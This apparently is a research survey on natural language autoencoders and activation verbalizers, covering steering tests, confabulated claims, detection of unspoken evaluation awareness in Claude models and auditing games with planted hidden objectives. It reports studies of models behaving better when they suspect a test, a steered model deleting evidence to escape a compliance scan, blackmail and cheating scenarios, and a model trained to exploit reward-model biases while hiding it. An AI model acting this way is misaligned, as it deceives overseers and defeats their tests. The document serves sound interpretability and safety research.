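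The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not preserve it well.

The experiment shows that the state at the line break affects a word several tokens later, which agrees with the 2025 finding. It is weaker evidence that the edit replaced one plan with another. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit seems to have overridden the rhyme instead of supplying a new one. The edited text also repeated "mouse" many times, and the researchers acknowledge that the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

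### A reward changed to a penalty

A second edit avoids the problem of repeated words. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. The reward does appear in the verbalizations, which describe the model as weighing odd and even answers.

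The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They steered at a single token, the bracket closing the reward code, with a vector averaged over five verbalizations of that token. Over ten repetitions of the whole procedure, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit replaces only the word for the consequence, so the vector can't have worked just by promoting a word that appears in the model's answer.

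Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the verbalization captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld draw a weaker conclusion, because in their view the steering may work much like adding a line to the prompt about a penalty for even numbers. The result would then show that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer.

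The vector may have only erased the reward, not turned it into a penalty. Opus 4.6 gives odd numbers whenever it has no reward information, so both changes would produce the same result. The random vector doesn't rule this out, since a random direction is unlikely to erase anything so specific. A better prompt would ask for any integer. Erasing the reward should then give a mixture of odd and even numbers, while a penalty on even numbers should give mostly odd ones. The researchers also note that the model's behaviour on the original prompt is brittle, so the result may not hold if the wording changes slightly.

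### When the wrong edit works just as well

An experiment from June 2026 shows that a single successful edit can be misleading. Researchers gave the open model Gemma 3 27B about 900 school competition problems and made it answer immediately, so that any working had to happen inside the model. Gemma got 763 of them wrong. A verbalization pointed reasonably clearly to the mistake behind the answer in only two of those cases.

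One of the two problems was to find the least positive integer $n$ such that $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, because 65 and 63 are both composite, but Gemma answered 561. The verbalization described a search for the smallest "pseudoprime" or "Carmichael" number, a composite number that passes a common test for primes. The smallest Carmichael number is 561. The researchers changed the text to describe a search for a power of two with composite neighbours and steered Gemma with the difference, and it gave the right answer.

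This correction doesn't show that the verbalization had identified the cause of the error. When the researchers tried 65 problems whose verbalizations seemed the most promising to correct, steering with a problem's own edited verbalization corrected 11 answers, and steering with a vector from a different problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation just before the answer can apparently move Gemma from a wrong answer to the right one, whatever the edited text was about.

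The control here, a vector from another edit, is stricter than a random vector. It is made the same way as the real vector, probably lies in directions the model uses, and lacks only the relevant meaning. The reward experiment would be more convincing with the same kind of control, such as a vector from an edit that changes the range of allowed numbers but not the reward.

### Changing one claim at a time

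Steering tests whether the edited text as a whole points in a useful direction, but a verbalization may contain a dozen claims, and a reader wants to know which to believe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Hiskias Dingeto, July 2026) tested claims individually on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model identified the specific claims in each verbalization and replaced them one at a time with false alternatives, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

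The reconstruction score in this test is

$$\tilde r(t) = \frac{\cos(R(t),\,h) - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

where $c_0$ is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and unrelated activations. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. If $t_{\neg c}$ is the text with claim $c$ changed, the claim counts as grounded when

$$\tilde r(t) - \tilde r(t_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

for some small threshold $\tau$. "Grounded" here means only that the reconstruction depends on the claim, which may be true or false.

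The verbalizations scored well on reconstruction, with an average of 0.84. But of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds because the test often misses claims that are grounded in the activation. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, correcting for this would raise the 2.1% to about 7.5%, which is still low. This correction is rough because specific facts may be harder to detect than topics. Repetition could also hide some grounding, since a verbalization that mentions a rabbit ten times would probably reconstruct the activation almost as well with one mention changed.

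The results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. The first language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. Most of its invalid edits changed the text around the claim as well, which made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. For the final results, Dingeto used a model that made valid edits 99% of the time.

The high overall score seems to come from the gist of the text. Paraphrasing a verbalization kept 89% of the score, while masking its content words left only 4%. Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation. After correction for chance, a linear probe recovered specifics from a single activation about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for the gist. When an activation lacks these specifics, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed prose has to get its details from somewhere else.

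### Private codes in a toy setting

The released NLA passes the reconstruction test even though the details in its explanations contribute little to the score. Dingeto's synthetic experiments found some false details that contributed a lot. The experiments used short stories built from templates, so the true content of each activation was known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that Mia was at a market carrying a mirror and would go on to paint, and the reconstruction score was 0.94. Changing "Mia", which was true, lowered the score by 0.01. Changing the false words "market", "mirror" and "paint" lowered it by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14.

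The reconstructor had therefore learned to use false words as a code. "Paint" is the clearest case because it refers to an event after the point where the activation was taken, so the activation could not have contained it. Codes like this appeared in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, reliance on the false wording collapsed but reliance on true claims remained, which indicates that the code was specific to the original verbalizer and reconstructor.

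It is less clear whether the released NLAs have such codes. Denamganaï also swapped reconstructors and found signs of private conventions in the NLA for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B. Even for Gemma, these conventions did not explain why verbalizations were poor at separating true accounts of a conversation from false ones.

### How often the text is wrong, and in what way

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims made by the NLAs Anthropic released for four open models. A language model split the verbalizations into separate claims and checked each one against the text.

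Yet a reader who saw only the verbalizations picked the real continuation of the source text from ten options 97–99% of the time, and correctly answered questions about such things as topic, sentiment and tense 79–86% of the time. A verbalization can be useful even when its details are wrong. For example, one source text gives the real name of a singer called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalization correctly conveys that the passage is about someone's real name, but gives the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

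Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in the NLA for Opus 4.6. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names, and false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the verbalizer named a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

They also looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones, such as checking whether a claim is repeated. They ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final verbalization were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in the verbalizations of earlier tokens. Repetition is useful evidence but not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations hold much of the same information and a verbalizer with a systematic error will repeat it.

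The other way is to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The trends were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. These tests also covered only claims about the input text, which a reader can verify against the text itself. There is no such direct check for claims about the model's intentions, and the same rules of thumb may not apply to them.

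### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better training will not fix this, because the reconstruction test checks only whether a description identifies a state, with enough detail to distinguish it from others. A description can pass without characterising the state, that is, without explaining what the state does in the computation.

They return to the Dallas question, where "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. Only the first phrase describes how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only what the two phrases have in common would give them the same score. An intervention such as the California swap could distinguish them, because only the first implies that changing the state will change the capital.

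In the deletion results, true claims helped reconstruction more than false ones, but Šekrst and Geld argue that this does not settle the question, because every deleted claim was about the input text and so the test covered only identifying claims. They also think that closeness to the right region of activation space explains the results as well as truth does, since true claims about a text tend to be closest, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones. They add that if the reconstructor penalised falsehood, training should have reduced the rate of false claims, which it did not.

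*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA warm-started on implausible claims produced reconstructions nearly as good as normal, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Denamganaï used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B to test separately whether judges could match an account to its conversation and whether they could pick the true account from close rivals. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and several rivals that changed one or two details. Judges then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Scores run from 0%, for a judge given evidence from the wrong conversation, to 100%, for a perfect ranking. Judges scored 58–74% for Qwen at matching accounts to conversations. At picking the true account from close rivals, a language-model judge scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma,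 compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

Those accounts still concern the text, but a further test concerned the model's own processing, specifically whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the verbalizations never mentioned the hint.

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that editing the verbalizations changed the model's behaviour. "Penalized" is a characterising word, and putting it in the text moved the model's answers in the direction the word implies. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but attribute it to the steering. In their view, the edited word made the reconstructor produce a different state, and the researchers learned what that state does only by watching the model's output.

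They are right that the reconstruction score played no part in this. But the reply is stronger than they allow, because steering also tests whether the reconstructor uses words in their ordinary sense. If an NLA had a private code that swapped "reward" and "penalty", its reconstruction score would be unaffected, but the edit would have pushed the model's answers the wrong way. A successful edit is therefore evidence against such a code for the words involved, but it doesn't test the many unedited words in the verbalization.

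Šekrst and Geld propose a similar procedure for claims about what a state does. The researcher edits the claim and measures whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares its behaviour with what the claim predicts. This is a sensible way to use an NLA, and it takes much less work than building an attribution graph. The mathematics experiment suggests also checking that vectors from unrelated edits don't have the same effect.

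### Whether the text adds anything to the input

A true verbalization may still be of little use if it repeats what a reader could learn from the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that predate NLAs for this problem. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary prompt and lets a copy of the model, with no additional training, continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a forerunner of activation oracles, fine-tunes the copy to answer questions about activations.

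The questions in the standard benchmarks were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The researchers compared both methods with the same model answering from the prompt text without access to activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
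| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average, so a good score on these benchmarks doesn't show that a method recovers any information beyond what is in the input.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the prompt from the activations, and had an ordinary model answer from the recovered prompt. This did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. A verbalizer could therefore be working out what the prompt said and answering from its own knowledge, without anyone noticing. They also gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked. It often answered with that knowledge, which could not have come from the target's activations.

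The same doubt applies to NLAs, although their task is harder than that of LIT, which reads the activations at every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all their tests of informativeness. In the mathematics experiment, the real verbalizations reconstructed the activations no better than verbalizations that a model invented from the problem and Gemma's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 also guessed the confusion over Carmichael numbers from the problem and the answer 561, without seeing a verbalization.

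Some results do go beyond the input. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language better from verbalizations than from the essay, and oracles have found secret words that never appear in the text. A fair test of a verbalizer therefore needs either a case like these or a comparison with a strong model that reads the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing found that Claude Opus 4.8 could identify native languages from the essays much more accurately than Qwen3-8B could, which leaves less for verbalizations to add.

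### Rewarding more than the average

Several groups tried to repair NLAs in the second half of 2026. One repair addresses a flaw in the reconstruction reward. The reconstructor produces a single activation for each text, so its best output points towards the average of all the activations that fit the text. Information that narrows down those activations without changing their average doesn't increase the reward.

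For example, suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$. A verbalization that correctly says "horizontal" rules out the last two. But the average of the remaining two is zero, the same as the average of all four. The expected squared error of the best guess is therefore the same with or without the word, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for including it.

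*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* introduces Flow-NLA, which replaces the guess with a task of removing noise. The reconstructor receives the text along with a blurred copy of the activation,

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and has to work out which part is noise. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the text helps, added up over many noise levels. If the blurred copy lies about halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the word "horizontal" now settles the matter, and the verbalizer earns a reward for it.

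The table compares Flow-NLA with the released NLAs and with new ones trained by the original method. "Questions" is the share of questions about the source text that a reader answered correctly from the verbalization. "Unsupported" is the share of claims that the source text contradicts or does not support.

| Model | Method | Questions | Unsupported | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
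| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| | Original method, rerun | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Released | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| | Original method, rerun | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Original method, rerun | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA cut unsupported claims by 9 to 17 percentage points compared with the reruns, and its texts were about as informative. For two of the three models, it did slightly worse on a test of predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of its claims are still unsupported, which is unsurprising because the new reward still measures how well the text predicts the activation, not whether the text is true.

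### Wider inputs and a reward for accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing changed both the verbalizer's input and its reward. A standard NLA reads one layer, but some information may be clearer at other layers. For six models trained to keep a secret word, the standard verbalizer revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from a layer before layer 24, the one it was trained on. Their version for Qwen3-8B reads 28 layers at once, plus a summary of the activations at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24.

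They then added a short final stage of 50 training steps. A language model sees the source text and four possible continuations, and gives each verbalization a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Training adds

$$\beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward, with $\beta$ set so that the two parts have about equal influence. Claims that the judge can't check, including claims about the model's inner state, earn nothing and cost nothing.

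The combined recipe outperformed the standard one on most of the tests. Reading more layers helped the verbalizer detect secret words and injected concepts, and the summary of earlier tokens helped it estimate when old books were written. The final stage improved accuracy but made the verbalizer somewhat less sensitive to injected concepts.

The explanations became vague when the accuracy reward ran throughout training. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the standard verbalizer gave the location as Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy throughout produced only a description of an academic event in a "likely university setting". The second description is more accurate but less informative.

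None of the changes made it easier to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, the question closest to what an auditor wants to know. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the mistake, and asked a judge to work out the same thing from the verbalization. Performance improved early in training and then stayed flat whatever they changed. They suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe found this kind of information in two other models, so in those cases at least, the problem is in the verbalizer.

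### Training the model to be easier to read

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes changing the model under study instead of the NLA. While the model trains, small linear predictors predict chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count towards the training loss, so the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the toy stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, 44% of the context words that a verbalizer stated were correct, compared with 6% without the extra training.

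The method works only for facts that someone chose in advance. Its effect also fades, and most of the benefit was gone within 250 steps when Dingeto continued to train Pythia without the predictors. A developer could use the method to keep certain information readable in a future model, but it would not help an investigator who has to audit a finished model without knowing what to look for.

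## Unspoken awareness of being tested

Researchers could check the Russian case against the training data, and the "mouse" edit against the line of verse that Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote. They have no comparable check when a verbalization describes the model as thinking it is being tested, because nobody can observe that belief and the model may never mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore validated their measure indirectly, by changing things that should change the belief and checking whether the measure changed too.

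Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because developers use tests to predict how a model will treat real users. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that models rarely do anything harmful after saying that they are being tested. Evaluators could set those transcripts aside and judge the model on the rest, but the rest may also make it look safer than it is if it can suspect a test without saying so.

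### Fifty tokens per transcript

For each Opus 4.6 transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and ran the verbalizer on each. A language model then graded every verbalization for signs that Opus thought it was being tested. A transcript counted as aware if at least one of its 50 verbalizations showed such signs. A separate grader checked whether Opus stated this awareness in its own output.

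The difficulty was to separate verbalizations that refer to a test from ones that only describe the kind of task. Two of the researchers graded 186 verbalizations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. These excerpts show where it drew the line:

| Test | Counted as aware | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | "this is a safety evaluation context" | "reasoning through tool availability and dataset access" |
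| SWE-bench (software problems) | "Consistent with swebench task format" | "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" | "Indian chemistry exam format" |

The first of the counted excerpts describes the situation as a test. The other two name a well-known benchmark, but a person can recognise the style of an exam question without believing they are taking an exam. So at least some of what the grader counts on the capability benchmarks is recognition of a format.

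Small error rates also add up when a single flagged token is enough to count a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one verbalization in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 verbalizations each, since $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. The measure therefore needs a baseline from transcripts in which the model has no reason to suspect a test.

### Three attempts to shift the belief

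For that baseline, the researchers used ordinary traffic from users who had agreed to the use of their data, traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, and internal company coding sessions. They compared these with seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the measure detected awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, but in under 1% of ordinary Claude.ai use.

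Measured awareness was above 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The 5% threshold is based on the internal coding sessions, where the measure flagged 2 of 50. With so few sessions, the true rate there could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%, so a score of 6% or 7% on a test is not clearly above the background rate. A score of 26% is much less likely to be noise.

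Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure had detected evaluation as a topic, although the model had no particular reason to think it was being tested.

The second manipulation was steering. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model is being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. They added this vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation length in the middle of the model. On all six tests they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it, including on two question-answering benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test.

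They also went back to transcripts from the original Opus 4.6 audit, in which the model had been steered away from awareness at several strengths on nine alignment tests. On six of the tests, there was almost no awareness even without steering. On the other three, both measured and stated awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

These results show that the verbalizer responds to a "testing" direction. But if the activations it read still contained the added vector, part of the rise came from the verbalizer describing what the researchers had just added, whether or not the model inferred anything from it.

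For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. One GPQA question lists the signals in a chemical spectrum and asks which of four lettered compounds produced them. In the new version, someone who has just made the compound in a lab casually asks which one it is. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were within the noise and measured awareness was already low on some tests before the rewrite.

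Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure moves in the right direction but is not calibrated. A score of 20% on a test doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary. They recommend using the score only to compare tests or conditions.

### The blackmail test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning any suspicion that it was being tested, but the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

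Across all the blackmail transcripts, though, measured awareness was lower than stated awareness. This was the only test where the model's written output stated more than 5% of the time that it was being tested, so it is the best available check on how much awareness the measure fails to detect.

Sampling accounts for part of the shortfall, because the responses run to thousands of tokens and the remark about testing takes up only a small part. If it filled 60 tokens of a 3,000-token response, 50 random tokens would miss it about 36% of the time. But the researchers found verbalizations with no sign of awareness even at tokens right next to the remark. The verbalizer can evidently miss a thought while the model is writing it down, so a low score is poor evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

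An easier method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. But the researchers point out that the model could infer the answer only when asked, from clues it had not connected during the original exchange, and that a deceptive model could lie. They speculate that a verbalizer is less prone to both problems because it receives a single activation and is rewarded for describing it fully. Šekrst and Geld reply that honesty doesn't guarantee accuracy, since people who misreport the causes of their own behaviour are often sincere.

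### Suppressing the suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came before NLAs, examined whether suspicion of a test changes what the model does. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared feature activity in an early version of the model with activity in the final one. On tests of misconduct, several of the features whose activity had increased most were related to fakery, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". On one set of synthetic scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the features there could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

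None of these labels mentions a test. The scenarios in that set were machine-written and closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so a feature for machine-generated text should activate on them. The feature's growth shows that the model had become more responsive to artificial text, but not that it had formed a belief about why the text was there.

The researchers then steered against 14 directions: ten SAE features and four derived from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of the 100 synthetic scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made these mentions significantly less frequent. Suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, in 8–9% of scenarios at most and usually in 5% or fewer. Steering ten random features with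 equal strength reduced the mentions less and led to no misconduct.

Results on other tests were weaker:

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct with suppression | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

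Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The comparison with Sonnet 4 supports this, especially on research sabotage, where a few percent of 50 prompts is only one to a few cases. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the synthetic scenarios.

In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan would expose its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. Without steering, it refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation" was suppressed, it deleted them. This is the audit's most direct sign that awareness of being tested can affect behavior without appearing in the output. However, the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about the deletion,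 and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its thinking.

A suppressed direction might also represent something besides awareness of being tested, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seem to concern good or bad conduct. This argument is convincing for the prompt pairs, but less so for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious". A model that represents fraud less strongly might be more willing to take part in it, whether or not it believes it is being tested. This feature had some of the strongest effects in a second experiment with longer, multi-turn audits. The direction from the "fictional" and "real" prompts did too, and it is better evidence for the role of awareness because the two prompts differ in only one word.

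Steering shows what effects a direction can have, so Anthropic also looked at runs without steering. It checked 1,000 responses from the earlier version to see whether four of the features predicted misconduct when the model hadn't mentioned a test. They did, but only weakly, so natural variation in these features explains little of the variation in behaviour.

### What later system cards report

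Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three families of scenario, including the blackmail one, because the model often said that it was in a test and probably suspected it in other cases too. In the report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again measured unspoken awareness and tried to suppress it. It found unspoken awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*, a wiki page that quotes the report. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness significantly more often than earlier models had.

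The November report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a rate of 43% for the automated behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from the 1-to-10 ratings described earlier, in which a 6 or higher means the readings link awareness to a choice the model made. They cannot be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview or the 50-token scores for Opus 4.6.

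As cheema points out, the report gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reader who learns that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts would want to know whether it made the model behave better or worse. The Sonnet 4.5 audit gave an answer to that question, despite its faults.

### A belief, or a response to formatting?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in Opus 4.6 tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object to calling it a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would also be stronger on tests than in real use, and would weaken when someone rewrote the prompts to sound natural.

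The objection is strongest against the realism edits. The chemistry rewrite both made the question more believable and removed its lettered options, so it can't show which change mattered. The objection is weaker against the steering results, because the steering vector came from matched prompts that differed in whether they mentioned testing, and so should contain little about benchmark formatting. Evidence is still needed that the same direction is active when the model reads an ordinary benchmark question. Researchers could check this in existing transcripts by comparing the vector with the activations that the grader flagged.

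Either kind of state is a problem for a developer if it makes the model behave better in tests than elsewhere, but the remedies differ. Rewriting prompts would fix a response to formatting, whereas a model that infers a test from an implausible plot would still infer it even if the prompt were better written.

An experiment could separate the two by varying the formatting and the evidence of a test independently:

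| Prompt | Reading if the state is a belief about testing | Reading if it tracks formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, clearly a test | High | High |
| Natural format, clearly real use | Low | Low |
| Benchmark format, clearly real use | Low | High |
| Natural format, clearly a test | High | Low |

The comparison of tests with real traffic uses only the first two rows, where both accounts predict the same result. A prompt for the third row could have a student paste in a multiple-choice question after a long conversation about homework. The conversation is needed because the multiple-choice format itself suggests a test, so the prompt has to include stronger evidence that it isn't one. A prompt for the fourth row has to imply a test without using the word, for example by including emails that contradict one another. If the prompt announced a test, the verbalizer might just be repeating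 it, much as it picked up the topic in the two coding sessions. A prompt about testing somebody else would be a good control for that.

Researchers could also apply Šekrst and Geld's edit-and-steer procedure to a verbalization from the blackmail test. They would change "safety evaluation" to "real request", leave any words about formatting alone, and see whether steering with the difference changes what the model does. They could then edit only the words about formatting and compare the two effects.

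None of the three manipulations of Opus 4.6 fills in the last two rows of the table. A small behavioural experiment comes closer to holding the format fixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (November 2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without one extra line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

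Information about a test can change what at least one model does, even when the formatting is almost identical. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Trying a sentence about monitoring by a customer would help to rule that out. The line's effect on Fable 5.2 suggests that the model wasn't already sure it was in a test, since it would then have had little to learn from the line. Running a verbalizer on both versions of the prompt would show whether the internal reading changes along with the behaviour.

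## Hidden objectives and everyday behaviour: do the tools help an investigator?

Researchers cannot directly check a reading of evaluation awareness, but they have built other tests with known answers. In an auditing game, they train a behaviour or goal into a model and see whether an investigator finds it. In a counterfactual test, they take an odd behaviour of an ordinary model, measure which edits to the prompt change it, and see whether a tool helps to predict those results. Tools that read activations have helped in several auditing games, but not in the one large counterfactual test of everyday behaviour.

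### A model that exploits its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret aim. It tries to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when those scores are mistaken. A reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others, such as a dislike of telling users to see a doctor, are not. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

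To win, an investigator has to find out what the odd habits have in common, which is that the model has learned that they exploit errors in reward models. Spotting a single habit, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe, isn't enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the earlier work on this game depended on access to the training data.

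People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) introduced an AI agent that can play any number of times, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers also used this game while developing the agent.

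Interpretability tools and the data search were the key to winning. Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose training data included the documents about the Oxford study, but they failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was a complicated way of searching for the incriminating documents. A developer auditing its own model could meet this requirement by training an SAE on all the data. Needing such documents would still be a problem if the model had pieced together its goal from many documents, none of which states it.

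### An NLA that had not seen the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and an SAE on generic text only, with nothing about the Oxford study, and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could find the root cause using just the NLA and conversation with the model. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, ran the NLA's verbalizer over the answer and found text about "known reward model biases", most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

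The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the study. It could have been recalling the study instead of reading it from the activation. But the activation evidently matters too, because NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. A more direct check would be to give the successful verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentions reward models. An auditor who only wants to find the cause may not care whether the verbalizer recalled it or read it from the activation.

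The choice of layer is a bigger worry in practice. The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An investigator with an unfamiliar model has no such hint, and could train an NLA at the wrong layer and conclude that there was nothing to find.

NLAs also raised the win rate for agents that could search all the training data, but they didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. They didn't help agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the Oxford documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Restricting the search to this text helped agents more than NLAs did, because agents with all the data assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly searched there.

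### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

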